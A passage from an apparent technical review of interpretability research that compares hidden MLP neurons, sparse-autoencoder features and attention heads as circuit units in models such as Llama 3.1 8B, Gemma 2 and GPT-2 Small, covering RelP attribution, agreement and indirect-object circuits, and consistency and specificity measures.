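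$$W_{\text{read}}\, m = (W_{\text{read}} R^{-1})(R\,m) .$$

The rotation changes every coordinate of the vector, but the network computes the same thing. (The normalisation step before each block divides by the vector's size, which rotation doesn't affect.) Little in training therefore favours putting "plural" on coordinate 17 over spreading it across thousands of coordinates.

A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry. Take two hidden neurons with values $(1, -1)$ before a ReLU, which turns them into $(1, 0)$. If the values are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$. The ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating them back gives $(1, -1)$. The two routes disagree, so the choice of axes affects what the network computes. Llama's MLP blocks have a more elaborate nonlinearity, but it also acts on one neuron at a time:

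$$h_j = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z),$$

where $x$ is the block's input, $g_j$ and $u_j$ are the neuron's two weight vectors, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. The first factor is called the gate. When it is near zero, it shuts off neuron $j$ and no other.

A privileged basis makes it easier for features to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Bricken and colleagues showed how polysemanticity can arise without superposition, and the neuron in their example also had its own nonlinearity. So whether hidden neurons make good units is an empirical question.

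Output coordinates give large circuits partly because the vector that one hidden neuron adds to the MLP output generally has some weight on all 4,096 of them. If a task depended on just one hidden neuron, a circuit of hidden neurons would have one node, while a circuit of output coordinates might need hundreds or thousands.

The attribution scores fit this account. Scores for hidden neurons varied more and had more extreme values than scores for the other coordinates, so a few top neurons accounted for more of the total effect. The top hidden neurons were also spread across the model's layers, while the top MLP output coordinates were mostly in the last two. Circuits of output coordinates may therefore have captured mainly the last step, raising the score of the right verb, and missed much of the earlier computation.

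### How RelP scores a unit

Arora and colleagues changed the attribution method to close the remaining gap. Integrated gradients, with ten points as before, takes ten backward passes and only roughly approximates the true average gradient. It was also designed for a network's inputs. Researchers have adapted it to internal activations in several ways, but not all of these versions keep the original guarantees, such as scores that add up to the output.

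RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, derived it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a network's predictions. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and were the first to apply it to individual hidden neurons. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on its partner, and record every unit's activation.
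2. For the original prompt, hold certain internal quantities constant, so that the nonlinear operations become simple multiplications.
3. Run one backward pass through this simplified network to get the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every unit.
4. Multiply each gradient by the difference between the unit's two activations.

| Operation | Quantity held constant | What remains |
|---|---|---|
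| Normalisation before a block | The size it divides by | Multiplication by a constant |
| Attention | How much each token contributes | A fixed weighted sum |
| SiLU, $z\,\sigma(z)$ | $\sigma(z)$ | $z$ times a constant |

RelP can correctly estimate a change in a SiLU's output where the ordinary gradient is zero. The function reaches its lowest value, about $-0.28$, at $z = -1.28$. The curve is flat there, so the gradient and any score based on it are zero. Yet raising $z$ to 0 would raise the output by 0.28. RelP holds $\sigma(z)$ at 0.22 and correctly estimates the change as $0.22 \times 1.28 = 0.28$. The estimate is exact only when $z$ changes to 0. If $z$ were 2 on the partner prompt, the output would rise by 2.04, but RelP would predict 0.71.

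These errors can lead a researcher to choose the wrong units, but they can't make a bad circuit score well. Arora and colleagues used the simplified network only to rank units, and measured faithfulness and completeness by ablating units in the original model.

### The half rule

Gated MLP blocks need one more correction. Even with $\sigma$ held constant, a hidden neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Write $s$ for the constant value of $\sigma(g \cdot x)$. Then

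$$h = s\,(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x), \qquad \nabla h = s\,\big[(u \cdot x)\,g + (g \cdot x)\,u\big],$$

and multiplying the gradient by the input gives

$$x \cdot \nabla h = 2\,s\,(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) = 2h .$$

The parts of the input thus together receive credit for twice the neuron's activation. For example, if $g \cdot x = 3$, $u \cdot x = 2$ and $s = 1$, the neuron's activation is 6. The gate and the other factor each get credit for all 6, for a total of 12. The half rule divides the gradient by two at each such multiplication, which restores the correct total.

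Without this rule, the error would compound, and a path through three gated MLP blocks would receive eight times its proper credit. Neurons in early layers affect the output through more blocks than neurons in late layers, so their scores would be inflated more and they would rank too high.

Arora and colleagues prove that, under the half rule, the credit passing through the network adds up to the output. The proof applies when the score uses a unit's whole activation, but not when it uses the difference between two prompts. The main agreement test uses that difference, so the evidence for RelP there comes from the ablation results.

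### Parity at about 200 neurons

With RelP, circuits of about 200 hidden neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete, averaged over the four sentence structures. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 hidden neurons at each token position, so these circuits contained far less than 0.1% of the available neurons. RelP only slightly improved the MLP-output SAE circuits and did not improve the residual-stream SAE circuits.

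One would expect this difference if poor attribution hurts neurons more than features. It also means the earlier comparisons did not treat neurons and features equally, even though they used the same attribution method for both.

RelP alone does not make neuron circuits as small as feature circuits. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had already tried it on Pythia-70M, following Marks and colleagues' procedure on three of the four sentence structures. RelP improved the neuron circuits somewhat, but it still took roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half the performance, while about 100 features explained most of it. Together, the studies cover all four combinations of units and attribution methods, though in two different models.

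| Units in the neuron circuit | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Vector coordinates, Pythia-70M | About 1,500 for half the performance | About 1,500 for half the performance |
| Hidden MLP neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | Somewhat more than the SAE features needed | About 200 for nearly all of it |

The choice of neurons therefore seems to matter more than the attribution method.

It is less clear how much better RelP is than simpler methods. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well estimated effects matched the real effects of replacing MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, on a task that involves choosing between two names. The correlation with the real effects was 0.956 for RelP's estimates and 0.006 for estimates from a single ordinary gradient. But Arora and colleagues also tested several methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which builds circuits from attention heads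 and whole MLP blocks. The benchmark measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. Across five tasks in Llama 3.1, RelP and the single-gradient method both scored 0.08, and the version of integrated gradients used in the agreement test scored 0.16.

Some of the improvement on agreement may therefore come from dropping a weak method, and a single ordinary gradient might have worked nearly as well as RelP. The agreement experiments compared only RelP and integrated gradients, so they don't settle this.

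### Replication in Gemma 2

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the 2B model, and only the smaller size for the 9B model. Hidden neurons again gave much smaller circuits than MLP output coordinates, about 100 times smaller in the 2B model. In both models, the neuron circuits were nearly as small as the SAE feature circuits. The larger SAE in Gemma-2-2B made little difference to the size of the feature circuits.

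Marks and colleagues had found that neuron circuits in Gemma-2-2B were 100 times larger than feature circuits. Switching to hidden neurons in the same model shrinks the neuron circuits by about the same factor. The two factors are not strictly comparable because the earlier circuits combined several parts of the model, but their similarity suggests that the original gap came much more from the choice of coordinates than from any general weakness of neurons.

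### Prompts without partners

For most behaviour in ordinary text, nobody has pairs of prompts that differ in only one property. Arora and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the attribution method saw only the original prompts. It scored each unit by its whole activation instead of the difference from a partner:

$$\text{score}(v) = v \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial v} .$$

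A neuron that responds to athletes in general can now get a high score. Even so, hidden neurons gave the smallest circuits of any unit type, and RelP again improved on integrated gradients. The ordering was the same when the researchers set ablated units to zero instead of to their averages.

This is a harder test of attribution, but it doesn't use natural text. The prompts came from the same four templates, and the metric still compared the correct verb form with the incorrect one.

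### Connections between neurons

Arora and colleagues scored an edge, a connection between two neurons, by estimating the fraction of the target neuron's activation that comes from the source neuron and multiplying it by the target's attribution score. For example, if the target has an activation of 2 and an attribution score of 0.6, and the source contributes 0.5 to that activation, the edge's score is $\tfrac{0.5}{2} \times 0.6 = 0.15$. This score estimates how much of the output depends on the path through both neurons.

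They started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which can have up to 500,000 edges between them, and removed the weakest edges. They got the best results by blocking gradients through the MLP blocks between source and target, so that each edge represented only a direct effect. About 100,000 edges then gave a faithfulness above 0.8. This method did better than either integrated gradients or RelP without the blocking.

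No one could read a graph with 100,000 edges. The experiment also used only hidden neurons, so it can't show whether features would need fewer connections. The evidence for parity concerns the number of nodes, but understanding how a circuit works also requires following its edges.

### What the agreement neurons respond to

The researchers also examined a 500-node circuit for prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition after it, the top neurons were mostly in middle layers and encoded whether the noun was singular or plural. At the last noun, just before the verb, they were mostly in late layers and encoded whether the verb should be singular or plural. The feature circuits that Marks and colleagues annotated had a similar division.

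Many of the neurons were harder to summarise than these roles suggest. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 is easy to understand, because it responds to plural nouns in several languages. But neuron 12056 in layer 19 has negative activations on English plural subjects such as "they", while its positive activations include Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". Descriptions written by a language model often missed the relevant role. For example, the description of neuron 4140's positive activations mentions words for "qualities or categories", and the researchers had to read the example texts to find the connection with plurals.

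### Tracing a question about state capitals

To see whether neuron circuits are useful beyond grammar, Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of the same Llama model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had used cross-layer transcoders to study the same kind of question in a different model and found features for each step.

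The method found 257 neurons with high attribution scores for the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups that match those in the Anthropic study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then steered each group by multiplying its neurons' activations by a constant between $-4$ and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

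One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across all 50 questions. Varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

These results show that individual neurons can correspond to recognisable steps in a model's reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that the 23 neurons explain the answer. The researchers chose those neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and chose a separate multiplier for each group. The other 234 neurons also had high scores, and the group names don't describe what they do. Shone and Dunlap later found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. The single "say a capital" neuron seems to affect the kind of answer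 the model gives, and the kind of answer may depend on fewer neurons than the fact itself.

The researchers also removed 12 neurons by hand before reading the circuits in their case studies. These neurons were active in every dataset and at many token positions, so they seemed to carry no information about the particular task. Leaving them out makes a circuit easier to read, but the model may still need them to produce its answer.

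### Neurons for addition

The addition study relied less on the researchers' judgement. Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the sum. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a neuron's score is higher on a random problem with a given property than on a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score is uninformative, while values near 0 or 1 mean it is highly informative.

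For each of the ten possible last digits, they found at least one neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. To check that the search doesn't find a matching neuron for just any property, they repeated it for the remainder after dividing the sum by other numbers. For numbers such as 3 and 7, whose remainders a model adding in base 10 doesn't need, the AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

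The automatic descriptions again missed most of these roles. One neuron contributes when the sum ends in 7, but its description was about the format of years in texts on US presidents.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same kind of structure when they compared transcoder features with neurons. Another team had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that carry out addition. In three transcoders for the model, most of the features that wrote to the same part of the output closely matched single neurons from this group. Only the matching features had strong effects. Removing their contributions reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

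### How researchers who train dictionaries have responded

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that feature circuits and neuron circuits are similar in size partly because they contain some of the same units. When they traced the same prompts once with transcoder features and once with neurons, many feature nodes matched neuron nodes that had similar connections and effects on the output. For all but one of the transcoders they tested, features that match a single neuron made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers. The explanation is incomplete because Arora and colleagues used SAEs trained on MLP outputs, which seem to learn fewer of these neuron-like features than transcoders do.

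In the same study, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that whether neurons match transcoders depends on the type of transcoder. They compared replacement scores, which measure how much of the traced influence from prompt to output passes through the chosen units rather than through error terms. With 10 to 100 units active per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

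In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced a faster way to find circuits. They applied it to SAE features because they consider neurons too polysemantic, and they conjecture that features also represent the model's processing more faithfully. The agreement results make that hard to assume for MLP blocks without testing features against hidden neurons.

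### Neuron groups across ordinary text

Agreement is one narrow behaviour, and the case studies also began with tasks people had chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched for neuron circuits without choosing the tasks first. They work at Goodfire, the company where Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues made their case for interpreting neurons directly.

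They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they scored neurons for the model's top prediction by multiplying each neuron's activation by an ordinary gradient, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together unusually often and divided the resulting network into "communities" of up to 128 neurons with a clustering algorithm.

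To test a community on new prompts, they ablated neurons at the last token position, in some or all of the layers that the community spans. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A community explained a prompt's prediction in those layers if it passed three tests:

- Removing the community changed the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
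- Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers also changed it substantially.
- Keeping the community while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers changed it only a little (at most 0.2).

At least one community passed in one or more layers for 10.3% of the new prompts, and in twelve or more layers for 3.3%. In a smaller experiment, real communities covered 9.94% of prompts, compared with 2.91% for communities whose neurons the researchers had shuffled within each layer. Small groups of neurons therefore explain part of what the model does on ordinary text, but this search found no such group for most prompts.

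Shilov and colleagues caution that 10.3% is not an upper limit. Their method can't find groups that work across several token positions, and they left out the last two layers. In the agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues examined, four of the five highest-scoring neurons at the last noun are in those two layers.

The study's results also depend heavily on how neurons are selected. In the smaller experiment, ranking neurons by activation alone covered 2.72% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities did. Ameisen and colleagues also selected their thresholded neurons by activation alone, so this result is another reason to doubt that baseline, although the two experiments measure different things.

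One community handles prompts ending in "an", where the next word should begin with a vowel sound. Six neurons in six layers are enough for most of these prompts. Removing them gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four neurons that are important for a large share of all prompts, while removing the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, gave only 0.053. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference because the others compensated, so ablating neurons one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

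Three of the four additional neurons are among the 12 that Arora and colleagues left out of their case studies. Shilov and colleagues kept all four in place whenever they tested whether a community was sufficient. The "an" result therefore depends on neurons that carry no task-specific information, and a diagram that omits such neurons may make the circuit look more self-sufficient than it is.

Grammar may suit neurons especially well. Only 2.9% of the communities that a language model classified were about grammar, but they accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the classified communities explained. Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model can spare a few neurons for a computation that it uses often and must get exactly right. If so, the parity between neurons and SAE features on subject-verb agreement may not extend to rarer or less clear-cut behaviour. Their study didn't test SAE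 features, so it can't show whether features would explain the remaining prompts.

A high benchmark score also doesn't show that a circuit works the same way as the full model. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which is about models trained to have few nonzero weights, argues that looking only for smaller circuits with better task performance can produce misleading explanations. The same risk applies to circuits built from features or neurons.

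### Attention remains outside the circuit

The 200-neuron result covers only part of how the model handles agreement. In "The secretaries near the cars", only attention can move information about the plural subject from the second word to the fifth, where the model predicts the verb. Arora and colleagues left the attention blocks intact when they tested hidden neurons, so their circuits relied on this step without including it. The scores show that 200 neurons are enough when all the attention heads work normally.

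The same limit makes it hard to compare hidden neurons with residual-stream features. Ablating those features can also remove what attention has written, which an MLP circuit keeps without counting it among its units. The fairest comparison is between hidden neurons and features from SAEs for MLP outputs, where the researchers found parity. For attention, they compared the coordinates of each block's output with SAE features for the same vector, but did not test individual heads.

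## Attention heads against neurons and features

The agreement experiments left out individual attention heads, although heads were the usual circuit units before researchers turned to features. The best-known head circuit, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), explains how GPT-2 Small chooses between two people's names. Other researchers later examined the same circuit with SAEs. A 2026 study compared neurons and features with larger components (heads and whole MLP blocks) on the same tasks.

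### The indirect object identification task

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple way to solve it is to find the name that appears only once.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, in two versions that differ in which name comes first. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. For GPT-2 Small, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

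"Interpretability in the Wild" traced GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification backwards from the output. For each head, the paper replaced only the signal the head sends directly to the output with that signal's value on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference changed. This method is called path patching. After finding the heads that affect the output directly, the paper looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

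| Class | Heads | Active at | Mainly attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Previous-token | 2 | Word after the first "John" | First "John" | Copies information about "John" one word forward |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" | Sends the same signal as the duplicate-token heads, by another route |
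| S-inhibition | 4 | Last word | Second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover | 3 | Last word | "Mary" | Raises the score of the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last word | "Mary" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last word | Varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

The circuit helped the researchers predict a mistake. Since the model depends on detecting repeated names, they added a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day." The model then preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Repeating the wrong name instead had no such effect.

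With all other heads mean-ablated, the 26 heads gave a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came closer to the full model. But ablating all three name movers in the full model lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads, which the smaller circuit leaves out, took over.

The researchers therefore used a stricter test of completeness than the ratio in the agreement experiments. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still performed similarly. The circuit and model did perform similarly when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the original logit difference.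 So even the 26-head circuit misses part of how the model does the task.

The attention-head circuit also excludes the MLP blocks, which the researchers left running. Without any MLP blocks after the first, the model could not do the task. The neuron circuits for agreement leave out the attention heads instead.

### What the S-inhibition heads send

The head circuit shows which heads matter, where they attend and which later heads they affect. It doesn't specify what information the heads carry, because a label such as "S-inhibition" describes only an effect on later heads.

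Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal indicates where it first appeared. To separate them, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts where one or both signals were different. Let $p$ be 1 for the original position signal and $-1$ for the reversed one. Let $t$ be 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated name and $-1$ for the other name in the prompt. The results roughly followed

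$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t .$$

Reversing only the position signal should therefore give $-2.31 + 0.99 = -1.32$, which means the model ranks the wrong name above the correct one. The measured value was $-0.99$.

Position thus matters more than twice as much as the name, but the researchers could not determine which kind of position the model used. Adding text at the start of the prompt made no difference, which ruled out the word's absolute position. They guessed that it was mostly the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name.

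### Features in the attention outputs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs to find a more specific answer. They trained one SAE for each layer of GPT-2 Small on the outputs of all 12 heads placed side by side, before the final projection mixes them. Each feature direction $d_i$ therefore has 12 slices, one per head. The relative length of a slice shows how much the feature depends on that head:

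$$\text{share of head } k \text{ in feature } i = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2} .$$

They read the ten features with the largest shares for each of the 144 heads. For about 90% of heads, these features were not all closely related, which suggests that most heads are polysemantic. An experiment without SAEs supported the claim that one head in layer 10 is polysemantic. Ablating it hurt the model more than ablating any other head in that layer, both at copying digits and at completing web addresses. The 90% figure is less certain because it depends on how broadly one defines a role. One head had ten features that all tracked the topic or context of a text, but the annotator counted it as polysemantic because the contexts were unrelated.

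For the IOI task, Kissane and colleagues examined layer 5, which contains induction heads. Hundreds of its features were active at the second mention of the repeated name on at least one prompt. When they ablated these features one at a time, only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. All three respond to repeated words, and which of them respond depends on whether the first mention came before or after "and". The position signal might therefore be just which side of "and" the repeated name was first on.

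The researchers tested this idea without SAEs. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6, at the second mention of the name, with outputs from altered prompts:

- In one version, they changed all the names and added text both at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured relative to setting these outputs to zero.
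- In the other, they changed only "and" to "alongside". The model kept 43%.

The first result rules out distance as the main signal. The second shows that the word "and" matters, though other words can partly replace it. The model kept 68% with "plus" and 29% with "including."

The features also showed that the name "S-inhibition" is only partly right. These heads reduce attention to the name after "and" when it is the repeated name (John in "When Mary and John") but increase attention to it when it is the correct answer (Mary in "When John and Mary"). On one path from layer 5 through an S-inhibition head to a name mover, eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in attention scores.

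This is good evidence that features can describe what a head carries more precisely than the head's label does. But the researchers did not test whether features give smaller or more faithful circuits than heads, and they used the head circuit to choose which layers to examine. They could not build a feature circuit for the whole task because their SAEs for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 reconstructed the activations poorly on these prompts. Layers 7 to 11 contain all the S-inhibition heads and name movers. The researchers suspect that late layers need a separate feature for each name, and that each name is too rare for an SAE to learn well. A supervised dictionary built from the known names could avoid this problem.

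### SAEs as a way to find heads

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, compared their method directly with head-level ones, but their circuits consist of heads. They used an SAE only to choose which heads to include:

1. Collect prompts that require the circuit and similar prompts that don't. For IOI, the second kind has a third name in place of the repeated one, so neither of the first two names is clearly correct.
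2. Train a small SAE on the outputs of all heads, using only ten prompts.
3. For each head and prompt, record which feature is the most active.
4. Rank each head by the share of its recorded features that appear only on prompts requiring the circuit.

They compared the resulting rankings with published head circuits for IOI, the greater-than task and completing Python documentation. They measured the match with AUROC, treating the heads in the published circuit as the correct answers. The SAE method scored higher than three existing methods on all three tasks, except that ACDC did better on the documentation task when the researchers ranked heads by their connections. ACDC ablates connections one at a time and can take hours, while the SAE method took seconds.

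Part of the improvement seems to come from the SAE. O'Neill and Bui also tried a simpler method, ranking heads by how much their average output differed between the two kinds of prompt. With ten prompts, this method did worse than the SAE. With about 500, its AUROC reached 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and greater-than, but on the documentation task it got worse as they added prompts.

The SAE method selected larger circuits than the published ones. For IOI, it selected 40 heads, which gave a logit difference of 3.62, close to the full model's 3.55. The published circuit's 26 heads gave 4.11 in the same test. For greater-than, the method selected 29 heads, while the published circuit has nine. The researchers chose the cutoff that best matched the published circuits, so the method might select circuits of different sizes for a new task.

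The IOI figures can depend heavily on the ablation method. The same 26 heads gave 3.10 in the original test and 4.11 in O'Neill and Bui's, a larger difference than the one between the two circuits. The original test replaced the activations of heads outside the circuit with averages over prompts with three names, and kept each circuit head only at the positions where it has a role. O'Neill and Bui kept each circuit head at every position and replaced the other heads' activations with those from prompts where the subject's name had been changed.

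Their experiment shows that a dictionary can help locate heads, but the experiment does not test SAE features as circuit units, because they did not interpret the features.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared all the main kinds of unit. They tested circuits for two properties, both of which a faithful circuit can lack: consistency, meaning that a task uses the same units from one prompt to the next, and specificity, meaning that a circuit matters more for its own task than for others.

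They used six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. Four of these came from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the units and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, consists of the units that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. Their measure of consistency is the average share of a prompt circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

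$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|} .$$

To measure specificity, they set a circuit's units to zero and recorded the loss in accuracy. Write $\Delta_A(S_B)$ for the accuracy that task $A$ loses without task $B$'s circuit. Then

$$\text{Specificity gap}_A = \Delta_A(S_A) - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A(S_B) .$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 80 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 30 points on average, the gap is 50 points. A gap of zero means the circuit matters no more for its own task than the other circuits do.

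The comparison covers three kinds of unit in Gemma-2-2B: "components" (attention heads and whole MLP blocks), hidden MLP neurons, and features from Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs. The results below are for integrated gradients and give the gap as a percentage of each task's original accuracy.

| | Components | MLP neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
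| Reuse | 91–100%, depending on the task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Average specificity gap | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Component circuits were consistent but not specific, while neuron and feature circuits were specific but much less consistent. Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate a task's mechanism and neurons are too fine to describe the task as a whole. Their preliminary evidence suggests that features don't solve the problem either. They reached the same conclusions about components and neurons when they replaced ablated units with averages instead of zeros.

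### How far the component result applies to heads

The component result is weak evidence about attention heads, because these circuits contained very few of them. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for an average IOI prompt had about 22 MLP blocks and two heads. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two sets of 22 must share at least 18. High reuse and a small specificity gap are therefore almost unavoidable.

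RelP, the other attribution method in the study, selected more heads, which made up 81% of its IOI circuit in this model. With RelP, the average specificity gap in Gemma-2-2B was 13.1 percentage points for components and 17.9 for neurons, compared with 0.4 and 26.0 with integrated gradients. Across all five models in the study, neurons were still clearly more specific under RelP, with a gap of 26.8 points compared with 5.4 for components. A fair test of heads would exclude MLP blocks from the ranking.

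The attribution method affected the component circuits more than the task did. Overlap here is the number of units that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Component circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Neurons and features in the same test

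Neurons and features also had similar specificity, differing by at most eight points on any task. Features had higher average reuse mainly because of addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. On the other five tasks, the averages were about 10% for neurons and 13% for features. Dictionaries four times as large did not improve reuse on the three tasks where the researchers tried them.

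This comparison has two weaknesses. It compares residual-stream features with MLP neurons, a mismatch that also affected the agreement test. The researchers also kept the SAE error terms in place when they ablated features. On these prompts, the error terms contained up to 53% of the variance in a layer, so the model may have recovered some of the missing information from them.

On IOI, ablating the task circuit's 256 shared features left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

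That fits Kissane and colleagues' suspicion that late layers have separate features for each name. It also suggests an advantage of heads, since one name mover head can copy any name, while a feature circuit may need a different feature for every name in the dataset. Heads may be better units for describing a general operation such as copying, while features may be better for describing what the model copies.

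This result doesn't rule out shared features that help with the task. Accuracy changes only when the model's top prediction changes, so it can stay at 100% while the preference for the correct name weakens. Kissane and colleagues measured the logit difference, which detects this weakening, and found three shared features that mattered in GPT-2 Small.

### Why circuit sizes do not compare directly

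The average task circuit in Gemma-2-2B contained 226 features or 2,242 neurons, but the selection rule contributes to this tenfold difference by favouring features. A prompt's neuron circuit contains the top 10% of all neurons, or about 24,000. Its feature circuit contains the top 10% of scored features, and a feature gets a score only if its activation differs between the prompt and its altered partner. About 10,700 to 31,100 features per prompt met this condition, so the feature circuits contained about 1,100 to 3,100 features. They were therefore already 8 to 22 times smaller than the neuron circuits before the researchers looked for shared units.

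The 226 features had about as much effect on accuracy as the 2,242 neurons. But to show that features are more compact, one would need to compare equal numbers of each, selected in the same way.

Even equal numbers can mean different things, because the units come from lists of very different lengths. As an illustration, suppose someone wants to specify which $k$ of $N$ units belong to a circuit. With no other information, this takes

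$$\log_2 \binom{N}{k} \text{ bits.}$$

The circuit sizes below are invented, but the totals are those of Gemma-2-2B.

| Hypothetical circuit | Bits needed to name its members |
|---|---|
| 10 of 234 components | About 57 |
| 200 of 239,616 neurons | About 2,330 |
| 200 of 425,984 features | About 2,490 |

The feature circuit and the neuron circuit both have 200 units, but the feature circuit takes more bits. The difference is less than one bit per unit, so the length of the list the units are chosen from matters much less than the number chosen. The component circuit takes by far the fewest bits, but it narrows down the computation the least. Each MLP block in this model contains 9,216 neurons, and the 24-component circuits for addition prompts included nearly 24 MLP blocks on average, or about 91% of the model's neurons.

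None of these figures includes the description needed to explain what a unit does. A head with several roles needs a description of each role and of which one the task uses. A feature may need only a phrase, such as "a repeated name that first appeared before 'and'". But a feature also depends on a dictionary that is not part of the model. Specifying the directions of these 425,984 features takes about 980 million numbers, or 2,304 per feature.

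## Indirect object identification: unsupervised against supervised dictionaries

It is hard to tell what an SAE has missed, because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. The IOI task comes close to providing one, since the head circuit shows which facts about a prompt the model relies on. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a feature dictionary from those facts and used it as a reference for judging SAEs. In the first version, from May 2024, the SAEs fell well short of the reference, but in the revised ICLR version (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), the best SAEs came close to it. Both versions compare dictionaries with each other, not with neurons, so they can show how far a learned dictionary falls short of a nearly ideal one, but not whether it is better than having no dictionary.

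### Three attributes and their average vectors

The supervised dictionary describes each prompt by three attributes. One such prompt is "Then, John and Alex were working at the school. Alex decided to give a ring to", and the correct next word is "John".

| Attribute | Meaning | Value in this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| IO | The indirect object's name, which is the correct answer | John |
| S | The subject's name, which appears twice | Alex |
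| Pos | Whether the IO name comes first or second | First |

The order attribute, Pos, corresponds to the position signal as Kissane and colleagues described it.

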